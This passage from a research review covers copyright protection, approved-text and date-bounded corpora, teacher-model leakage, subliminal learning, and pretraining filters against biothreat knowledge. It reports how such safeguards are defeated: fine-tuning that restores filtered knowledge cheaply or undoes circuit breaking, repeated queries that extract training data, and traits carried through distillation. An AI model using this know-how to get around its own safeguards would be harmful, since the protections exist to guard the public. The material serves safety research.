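Computing these minimums for every possible text is impractical, so the paper also proposes a version that draws an answer from an ordinary model trained on all the data. This version rejects the answer and draws again if the answer is much more likely under that model than under either of the models trained on half the data.

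Unlike differential privacy, this method adds no noise to training, but it protects only the model's answers. Anyone who had the weights could run q₁ alone and get the book from its training data, so the method suits deployments that keep the weights private. It is also a poor way to protect personal facts, because even a leak too small to copy a novel can reveal whether someone has an illness, which takes only one bit.

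Repetition is a problem here too. If both halves of the data contain the same book, both models may memorise it, and taking the minimum no longer removes it. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping related documents before the split, or splitting the data into more parts when a work may appear several times. This is hardest for famous books, because people copy and quote them all over the web, and models probably also memorise these books best.

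### Cohen's objection

Cohen proves that a model can meet the definition and still copy its training data word for word. His example is a training method that adds a lookup table to an ordinary model, matching a description of each work's ideas to its full text. When a user enters the description of a book, the model trained on the half of the data containing that book returns its text with probability one. The other model gives the text a tiny, nonzero probability. The combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities for each answer, which is zero for everything except the book's text, so after rescaling it prints the book every time.

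The theorem allows this because the two models barely overlap on that prompt, so k can be very large. Cohen shows that even requiring the same small k for every prompt fails when a user asks many questions. His example is a model that answers each question with a slightly biased coin toss, where the direction of the bias reveals one bit of the training data. Each answer is almost indistinguishable from a fair toss, so k can be as small as the developer likes, but a user who repeats every question often enough can still recover the entire dataset.

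Cohen built these models to make a point about the definition, and he accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings. But he also discusses some evidence of a practical weakness. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image model by generating many images and keeping the closest match, which raised the chance of a copy from 0.4% to 13.6%, or from 8.5% to 77.4% with specially optimised prompts. They had changed the protection method slightly, so Cohen doesn't regard the matter as settled.

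His own proposal returns to differential privacy. He proves that differentially private training protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it, provided that no copyrighted work's expression appears in more than one training item. The limit on the risk weakens as the number of copyrighted works grows. Cohen thinks a developer could check tens of thousands of items for repeated expression, which may be enough for fine-tuning, but he calls checking pretraining data hopeless.

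Others have kept near access-freeness and tried to make it practical. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, combine a strong model with a small "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, their method stays as close as possible to the strong model without moving further from the safe one than a set budget allows. They tested it on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, with Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model. At settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models, 53% of the factual claims in biographies generated with the method were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. The method ran about 10% slower than the strong model.

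The main guarantee from He and colleagues limits an average, so it allows occasional complete copies, as with mutual information. For example, with a total budget of 20 bits, a passage that the safe model would produce with probability 2⁻¹⁶⁰ could still appear about one time in eight. They also offer a worst-case version, which gave more fluent but less factual text for the same reduction in copying. Both versions limit each answer separately, so neither prevents copying through repeated questions, as in Cohen's example.

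## Training only on approved text

*Anchored Decoding* uses a small safe model trained only on openly licensed text. A developer can restrict a deployed model in the same way by training it on an approved-text corpus, which contains only sources that meet a stated rule. Such a corpus excludes a document until someone shows that it meets the rule, whereas a web-crawl filter lets through anything it fails to recognise as unwanted. This is the strictest form of dataset restriction, but it can still fail if the documents' records are wrong or if a later training stage adds other text.

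### From the rule to the finished model

The developer begins with an admission rule that people or programs can check for each document. For a date rule with cutoff τ, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) defines the permitted text as

T(τ) = {σ : date(σ) ≤ τ}

where σ is any piece of text. The paper applies this condition both to the pretraining text and to the examples for instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions.

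To apply a rule, the developer needs a provenance record, which shows where each document came from and why it qualifies. These records are often wrong. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes "license laundering", where someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. Several large web corpora also carry an open licence that covers the collection but none of the documents in it. Kandpal and colleagues left out entire sources whose licences they couldn't trust. To find openly licensed web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for Creative Commons markers. A page may carry such a marker for a single picture, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those with an open licence on everything.

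The next step is deduplication, which makes the model less likely to memorise passages word for word but doesn't change which facts the rule allows in. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. A small corpus reduces the benefit of deduplication, because the developer has to train on the same text several times. Kandpal and colleagues planned for up to six passes over their smaller sources, and in a longer run they made 16 passes over some sources.

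Training only on approved text has to start from random weights, because a model fine-tuned on approved text keeps much of what it learned before. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that models they trained from scratch on modest historical corpora kept periods separate better than fine-tuned models did. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can also carry outside information, since developers build its vocabulary from a sample of text. Kandpal and colleagues built their tokenizer from their own corpus. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did the same in *A Language Model from 1913* to keep out modern vocabulary.

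The last step is to control all later training, including instruction tuning and any training on ratings of the model's answers. This has proved difficult because developers now usually get much of the data for this training from other models.

### Openly licensed text

The Common Pile contains about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, computer code, old books and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. Each document has to be in the public domain or have a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Kandpal and colleagues used a filtered version to train two models with 7 billion parameters each, Comma v0.1-1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion.

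Comma v0.1-1T beat ordinary models with the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. It did especially well on programming and academic knowledge, but worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues point out that their corpus has few personal blogs and pages about hobbies or sports, which matter for that test. The ordinary models were from 2023 and 2024, but Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, outscored the Comma models on most benchmarks. The licence rule therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly at a fixed training budget, but it limits how far a developer can increase the budget without repeating text.

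A licence rule filters texts by copyright status, regardless of subject. The Common Pile includes open-access medical articles and millions of patents, so a Comma model may well be able to reveal a good deal about virology. The rule also lets in some copyrighted writing, because public-domain government documents sometimes quote copyrighted books.

*SILO Language Models* (2023) addresses the shortage of open text by keeping riskier text out of the model's weights. The model, SILO, is trained only on the Open License Corpus, a collection of low-risk text, and the riskier text goes into a separate datastore. As SILO generates text, it looks up stored passages that resemble the current context and mixes the tokens that followed them into its own predictions. Without the datastore, SILO did well on the kinds of text in the open corpus but fell short on others. Adding the datastore greatly narrowed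 the gap with Pythia, a family of models trained without such restrictions, and sometimes closed it.

If an author objects, the developer can delete the text from SILO's datastore without retraining the model. Until then, the model can still use the text, so a developer who kept a secret there would need to restrict access to the datastore, as with the separate database that O'Brien and colleagues suggest. A licence rule is also hard to apply. The Open License Corpus has only 0.85 terabytes of text from 12 sources, but according to Kandpal and colleagues it includes conversations from the website Hacker News, which have no open licence.

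### Text from before a certain date

A date rule allows text on any subject, as long as it is old enough. Researchers want models trained this way mainly because ordinary ones know what happened later. Researchers can't fairly test whether a stock market crash was predictable from earlier news by using a model that has read about the crash. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight.

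Some of these models have recent cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models limited to text from before 1918, describes the ChronoGPT series, which has one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. Others have much earlier cutoffs. Göttlich and colleagues trained the Ranke-4B models, which have 4 billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained for about 2.6 passes over a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of that corpus comes from books in Harvard's libraries.

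To see how the date rule affects performance, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same architecture and amount of compute. Talkie did worse than the twin on average, especially on tests of knowledge. The gap shrank by about half when they removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

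Transcription errors may explain part of the remaining gap. Software transcribes old books from images of their pages and makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern wording in the tests also matters. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

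### Testing the cutoff

A model's answer doesn't show what licence its source had, so outsiders can't easily notice mistakes in an openly licensed corpus. A cutoff date is easier to test. If a model with a 1913 cutoff can describe the Second World War in detail, it must have been trained on later text at some stage.

One test measures how much an event surprises the model. It takes the loss L on a short description of the event, using natural logarithms, and converts it to bits per byte of text:

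BPB = L / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Levine and colleagues found a similar increase when they gave talkie nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. These increases suggest that the cutoffs mostly work, but a few leaks would hardly change an average over thousands of events.

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked several models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. Each question described an event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the information. The table gives the results for instruction-tuned versions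 where these exist, along with the untuned models' scores on ARC-Easy, where guessing would give about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | ARC-Easy | Earlier events, strict / relaxed | Later events, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
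| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 33.9% | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 30.3% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

For comparison, Qwen3-4B scored 77.4% on ARC-Easy, and the largest GPT-2 again scored about 51%.

The leak rates are low partly because these models recall little about any period. TimeCapsuleLLM leaked nothing, but it also described almost no events from before its cutoff. TypewriterLM got something right about 20.3% of the earlier events and 0.6% of the later ones, so its rate for later events was about 3% of its rate for earlier ones. For talkie, the ratio is just under 2%. These ratios are a better guide than the leak rates to how much later knowledge the models absorbed, but they are still rough, because a model can meet the relaxed standard with a lucky guess.

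The test also misses leaks. In the published run, Talkie got no later event right under the strict standard, but in a previous run it correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. Levine and colleagues report that it can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. So even when the rule is a simple cutoff date, a low score on one set of questions doesn't show that the corpus contains no later text.

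### How later text gets in

Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to wrong dates in the library records. Books were dated by the year of printing, but a journal or other series could be dated by the year it began. The model learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source was the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which has been published since 1789. Luo and colleagues couldn't find where the model had learned that the International Labour Organization dates from 1919.

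A correctly dated work can also contain newer text, because later editors add introductions and footnotes. *presci-6L256d*, a personal project to train a very small model on works from before 1543, found later vocabulary in about a quarter of the raw texts it sampled. Nearly all of it came from nineteenth-century translators' prefaces and editors' notes. Cleaning the texts removed most but not all of it.

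Digitisation can also add modern text. Luo and colleagues note that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still printed the phrase "Digitized by Google". They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their own corpus. Levine and colleagues found that newer transcription systems based on modern AI models read old pages more accurately but sometimes inserted modern facts. A developer who uses such a system to fix bad scans may therefore add modern facts to the training text, where they are less obvious than a stamp or web address.

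Levine and colleagues tried to catch later text with a classifier that looks for anachronistic words and phrases, but an early 7-billion-parameter version of talkie still showed knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. The Ranke-4B team handled uncertain dates more cautiously. They drop documents with doubtful dates and use the latest date when several are possible, according to a user posting for the project in *History LLMs*, a Hacker News thread opened by iamwil (2025). This loses some old text but makes it less likely that a misdated modern document gets in.

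A model's factual knowledge is easier to test than its attitudes. Luo and colleagues warn that a model may have absorbed social values from after 1913 without their tests detecting it.

### Knowledge from teacher models

A developer can also bring in outside knowledge by training on text written by another model, often called the teacher. Microsoft's phi models, which began in 2023, are an early example. They learned largely from textbook-style passages and exercises written by a larger model, along with text selected for its educational value. The aim was good performance from small models, and the rule for choosing text mainly concerned its style and educational value. It kept a subject out only if the teacher didn't write about it. The teacher's own training data therefore becomes part of the provenance record, and the developer may know very little about that data. Kandpal and colleagues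 avoided text from language models altogether, but their reason was licensing. It isn't clear whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

Developers of date-bounded models face this problem at the instruction-tuning stage, because there are no chatbot conversations from 1913 to train on. For talkie, Levine and colleagues first built questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to prefer the better ones. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

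A conversation partner can pass on much more information than a judge, because it can state modern facts directly. A judge's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so a judge can't easily teach a model the history of the Second World War. But if talkie has already learned a later fact from a misdated document, a judge with modern knowledge may reward it for stating that fact. Judges can also affect style. Levine and colleagues say that the 7-billion-parameter version of talkie spoke in listicles after this training. Distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's outputs, can convey even more than conversation when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

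Some developers use a modern model to screen the instruction-tuning data. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses a small OpenAI model to select "timeless" examples, such as mathematics problems, and discards the rest. The model is prompted to check whether a fact could become outdated, not whether it is later than the cutoff. The prompt's examples of acceptable text include a statement about what version 18 of React, a programming library, introduced. That statement will stay true, but React 18 came out in 2022, so the statement would be a leak in a model with a 2010 cutoff.

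Luo and colleagues used a stricter method. They accepted an answer for instruction tuning only if every word and number in it came from a particular passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They allowed small corrections to spelling and scanning errors. A program checked every answer and threw out any that broke the rule. This can't stop someone from arranging old words into a modern idea, but it makes that much harder. Modern models were still involved, since Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions for these answers and another model ranked the results. Luo and colleagues then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for about 288,000 more answers.

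The restriction didn't seem to hurt TypewriterLM much. On 376 prompts suitable for a historical model, one version of it won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, whose developer had used answers freely written by modern models. The comparison is imperfect because TypewriterLM is more than twice as large.

The effect of teachers on factual recall is harder to determine. Before instruction tuning, talkie passed the strict test for 2.9% of earlier events; afterwards, it passed for 34.5%. Some of this increase could come from Claude's side of the conversations. But TypewriterLM also improved, from 0.9% to 6.2%, after tuning on answers taken only from old text. Learning to answer questions probably accounts for much of the change in both models.

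### Subliminal learning

A teacher model may pass a trait to a student model even when the teacher's text seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a teacher to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, which affected the style of its answers as well as which animal it named as its favourite. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

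The effect depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. When Cloud and colleagues built them from different base models, the trait generally didn't transfer. A likely explanation is that the trait slightly changes all of the teacher's responses, including number sequences. If the student started with the same weights, learning to imitate these small differences changes its weights in a way that also produces the trait. In a model with different weights, the same adjustments would have other effects.

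This makes subliminal learning an unlikely route for Claude's knowledge to reach talkie, which started from its own random weights. It could matter more to a developer who makes filtered and unfiltered versions of a model from the same initial weights, then uses the unfiltered one to write training data for the other. Removing every mention of the forbidden subject from that data might not keep the knowledge out of the filtered model. But the experiments with language models mainly transferred traits and preferences, which is much less than a working knowledge of virology. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, ordinary training of all the weights may carry less of this risk. The paper's analysis is limited to open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its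 fine-tuning service works.

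## Filtering whole documents out of a web corpus

A corpus of approved text usually leaves out most of the web, and it may still cover a hazardous subject. A developer can instead start with a large web crawl and remove the documents about the forget domain, which is the knowledge the model should lack. The retain domain is everything the model should still know. The filter has to pick out the unwanted documents from hundreds of millions of others.

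O'Brien and colleagues tested document filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They changed only the training data, so any large difference in what the models knew should come from the filter. They tried to filter out the biology that WMDP-Bio uses as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons.

### How the filter chose documents

The models first trained on about 500 billion tokens from 410 million English web pages. They then trained on another 50 billion tokens in a phase called annealing. Half of the annealing text also came from the web, and most of the rest was scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of following instructions.

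The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 terms. To build it, O'Brien and colleagues gave about 15,000 papers from the WMDP-Bio collection to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked it for technical terms that rarely appear outside science. They then asked it whether each term was relevant to biological risk, and dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. Some of the remaining terms are quite general, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells". The filter flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. This simple text search leaves about 92% of the web pages unflagged.

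A classifier can then check the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, to estimate the probability that a text contains the proxy knowledge. Nearly all their labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear in other kinds of text, so they also trained the classifier on papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles.

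The classifier reads long documents in pieces, and the filter removes the whole document if the classifier flags any piece. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they set the threshold at a probability of about 1%. This removed about 5% of the annealing documents, whereas a threshold of 50% would have removed about 2%.

Building the filter and running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model. The blocklist needs no graphics processors, and the classifier runs only on the documents that the blocklist flags.

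O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter, which they call strong and weak. In the main training phase, both use only the blocklist, which removes 8.42% of the web pages, or about 34.5 million. On the annealing data, the strong filter again uses only the blocklist and removes 9.36% of the documents, while the weak filter adds the classifier and removes only 4.96%. The weak filter replaces the removed documents with ones that the blocklist flagged but the classifier passed, so that the model still trains on a similar amount of scientific text. The filtered models repeated a little of their remaining data to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered one.

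On a set of labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted texts (its recall), but only 44% of the texts it flagged were unwanted (its precision). The researchers didn't measure these rates on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. The finished models had learned little about the subject, so the researchers inferred that the filter was catching most of the relevant documents.

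### What the filtered models knew

Models can guess many WMDP-Bio answers from the wording of the options, so O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions of the test. One keeps the multiple-choice format but drops the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other, a cloze test, never shows the model the options together. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

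The table shows the results, along with scores on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge) and the average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter on web pages | Filter on annealing data | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
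| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

On the cloze test, filtering lowered scores to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice test, the weak filter removed half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. The filtered models' scores are too close to rank them, since with 868 questions a score can easily move by a point or two through luck.

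A filtered model might also do badly because it has seen fewer biology questions in this format. To check, the researchers further trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after running the blocklist over them. Both models' scores on the proxy questions rose by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

Filtering did little harm to general knowledge. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly changed it. The weak filter's apparent improvement in the general average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The paper reports LAMBADA scores of 47.1% and 51.9% for the unfiltered model in different comparisons, so a gain of seven points on this test may not mean much.

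O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much harmless text had so little effect. They concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. The last row of the table also suggests that the blocklist removed many documents unnecessarily, because a model did about as well when the classifier restored some of them.

Even the unfiltered model scored lower on the full WMDP-Bio test than other models of its size. It reached 52.8%, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4%. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could pass 50%, to save computing time for more filtering experiments. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep a relatively weak model from learning this material. A stronger model might learn more from the documents that the filter misses.

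### Comparison with circuit breaking

Circuit breaking suppresses knowledge after a model has been trained. It trains the model further so that text on a forbidden subject scrambles the model's internal activity, while its activity on other subjects stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their unfiltered model, both alone and combined with latent adversarial training, which teaches the model to resist deliberate disturbances to its internal activity.

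In ordinary use, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. It lowered multiple-choice scores more but cloze scores less, and neither method harmed general knowledge much. Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when the prompt included worked examples of similar questions, but worse, on average, against automatically optimised prompts.

The difference was much clearer once the researchers trained the models further. They first used ordinary Wikipedia text, which taught the models nothing about biological threats. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, much as unlearning did when Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unrelated examples. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

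They then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-Bio papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the benchmark's questions came from those papers. All the models improved. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. They call this tamper resistance, but they don't claim that a filtered model could withstand unlimited training on good data.

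Earlier studies had used much less training to attack models of at least a billion parameters. The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues found in those studies ran for 3,000 steps, and most were far shorter. The comparison is rough, since a single step can use anywhere from one example to more than a hundred.

Filtering looked weak in one test, in which the researchers interfered directly with the models' internal activity. The filtered models then did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the interference made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general and didn't bring out any knowledge of biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts with worked examples.

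### Teaching the model false biology

If leaving out true documents makes a model hard to tamper with, adding false ones might make it harder still, because an attacker would have to correct the model's mistakes as well as teach it the facts. Anthropic had already reported some success in changing a model's beliefs with invented documents, so O'Brien and colleagues tried the method on a larger scale.

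The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the WMDP-Bio papers. One changed names, numbers and technical terms in ways a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other replaced the science with a jumble of school-level cell biology. The example they gave Claude for this version describes the anthrax bacterium as "a nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". They mixed each version into the annealing data of a strongly filtered model.

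Training the filtered models on false documents didn't work. The models learned the real biology slightly more slowly during fine-tuning, as measured by the multiple-choice test, but they resisted the other attacks no better and sometimes worse. The false documents often raised the models' scores on the proxy questions, even though the documents contained no correct answers.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents made the models familiar with the field's vocabulary, which helped them pick out plausible answers. Claude also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors in different papers probably contradicted one another. A model trained on many conflicting accounts of a virus has no consistent falsehood to learn. A more carefully planned set of falsehoods might work better, but it would be harder to produce and would also give honest users wrong answers.

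### When the prompt supplies the facts

Filtered models can still use facts about the forget domain that appear in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues showed with a 1,000-question test. They had Claude write the questions from the abstracts of WMDP-Bio papers, asking for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. Even with the abstract, the filtered models scored slightly below the unfiltered one, perhaps because prior knowledge of the subject makes a passage easier to use.

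The test gave each model the right abstract, which O'Brien and colleagues compare to a search tool that never returns an irrelevant or misleading page. A filtered model might do worse with a real search tool, because it would have to judge which results were relevant to a subject it knew little about. Each question also required only one short passage, so the test doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine many papers into a working plan.

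Circuit breaking helps here because it reacts to the subject, wherever the information comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when the abstract was in the prompt. But an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model before giving it the abstract. When O'Brien and colleagues combined these two attacks, every defence they tested failed. The fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplied the information that filtering had removed.

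For an open-weight model, the main benefit of filtering is that attackers don't get a model that knows the field well enough to explain things they wouldn't have thought to look up.

### The price of putting the knowledge back

The 305 million tokens used to attack the filtered models amount to about 0.06% of the models' original training text. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors for four fine-tuning runs. From this, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one run takes close to ten hours on a single processor, or about $50 at $5 an hour. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

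The two papers describe the result of the attack differently, even though the UK AI Security Institute had researchers on both. Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues say their filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one after that much training. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the $50 run restored only part of the missing knowledge. The attack would still be inexpensive, since ten times as much training would cost about $500, although a model would presumably learn less with each pass through the same papers.

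O'Brien and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2025 that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many. Anyone who can run 100 steps has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more. They argued that getting good data is harder. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get considerable help from experts. Maiwald and colleagues partly agree. Their own estimate assumes that a suitable dataset is readily available, but they note that this may not be true and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model.

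In an experiment that supports the argument about data, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on 80,000 of the documents their classifier had rated most suspicious, instead of on the WMDP-Bio papers. With the same number of tokens, these documents restored less of the proxy knowledge than the papers did, especially on the cloze test. Text that an attacker could gather from the web with a decent filter was therefore less useful than a collection chosen by experts. The researchers expect the gap to narrow for an attacker who has everything the filter removed, so they didn't publish those documents, as a precaution.

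But $200,000 probably overestimates what an attacker would have to pay. It includes the cost of writing the test questions and of material on other subjects, such as computer security. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public database of research, and anyone willing to register can apply for the finished collection. However, dangerous knowledge may be much harder to collect than this harmless proxy, since less of it is public and an attacker may not recognise which papers matter. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to how much a model learns from it.

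The filtered knowledge also has to be restored only once, because the group that does it can publish the new weights for everyone else to download for free. Filtering therefore seems most useful against people working alone who have little data or expertise. O'Brien and colleagues hope it will be enough against attackers who are short of data. A well-funded group could get around filtering, but it could also hire biologists and would depend less on the model.

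### Anthropic's experiment

Large AI companies can afford to run many experiments like this, but they publish little about their pretraining data. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the *Deep Ignorance* study, calls them "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She attributes this to competition and worries about copyright. OpenAI has said that it filtered the training data of its 2025 open-weight model for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned such filtering said precisely what or how much they removed, or how they tested the result.

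In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared six kinds of classifier for finding it. The simplest counted names from a list of dangerous items. Another was a statistical model of words and word pairs that needed little compute. A third compared how well two language models predicted each document. One of the models specialised in harmful text, and if it predicted a document much better than the other did, the document was probably harmful. The remaining methods used a language model to judge each document, either prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of harmful content or fine-tuning a much smaller model on labelled examples.

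To compare the classifiers, Chen and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Claude over the whole training corpus would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the small model. They also tried having Claude recheck the documents the small model flagged, and adding the list of names as a further filter.

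Rechecking with Claude made the filter worse, and the models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on questions about weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. The list of names made no consistent difference. Chen and colleagues think their test documents were too unlike real ones. They had no labelled web pages, so they used Claude's answers to harmful and harmless exam questions, and a classifier that does well on these may do badly on the mixture of pages in a real crawl. They chose to use the small model alone for filtering.

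F1 may be the wrong score to maximize when filtering documents. It weights precision and recall equally, but a model can learn the forbidden subject from a missed document, while a harmless document removed by mistake often has close substitutes elsewhere in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist with an F1 score of only 0.61 on their test set, and it still reduced the models' cloze scores to chance level.

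Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They took the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of error of 0.4 points on each. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing:

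(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The model showed no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisy, rising at some filtering thresholds and falling at others. More aggressive filtering lowered chemistry and biology scores the most, as expected, since those subjects are closest to the forget domain.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect than O'Brien and colleagues, whose strong filter cut the score on the full WMDP-Bio test from 52.8% to 39.9%, nearly half of the margin over guessing. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, subjects and filters. O'Brien and colleagues also removed a large part of their data on purpose, whereas Chen and colleagues looked for a threshold that left harmless skills intact. Chen and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing results at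 several, so their figure of a third may slightly overstate the effect.

Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model with expert knowledge of the subject. Chen and colleagues also left to future work whether fine-tuning or information in the prompt could restore what the filter had removed. Their study therefore supports the claim that a developer can reduce hazardous knowledge without much harm to other skills, but not the claims about tamper resistance.

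### Why toxicity is different

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies from 2025, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Both teams trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text, then gave them ordinary safety training. These models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models that had seen the harmful text.

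Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. If a model sees no racist insults in pretraining, for example, later safety training may be less effective at teaching it which remarks to avoid.

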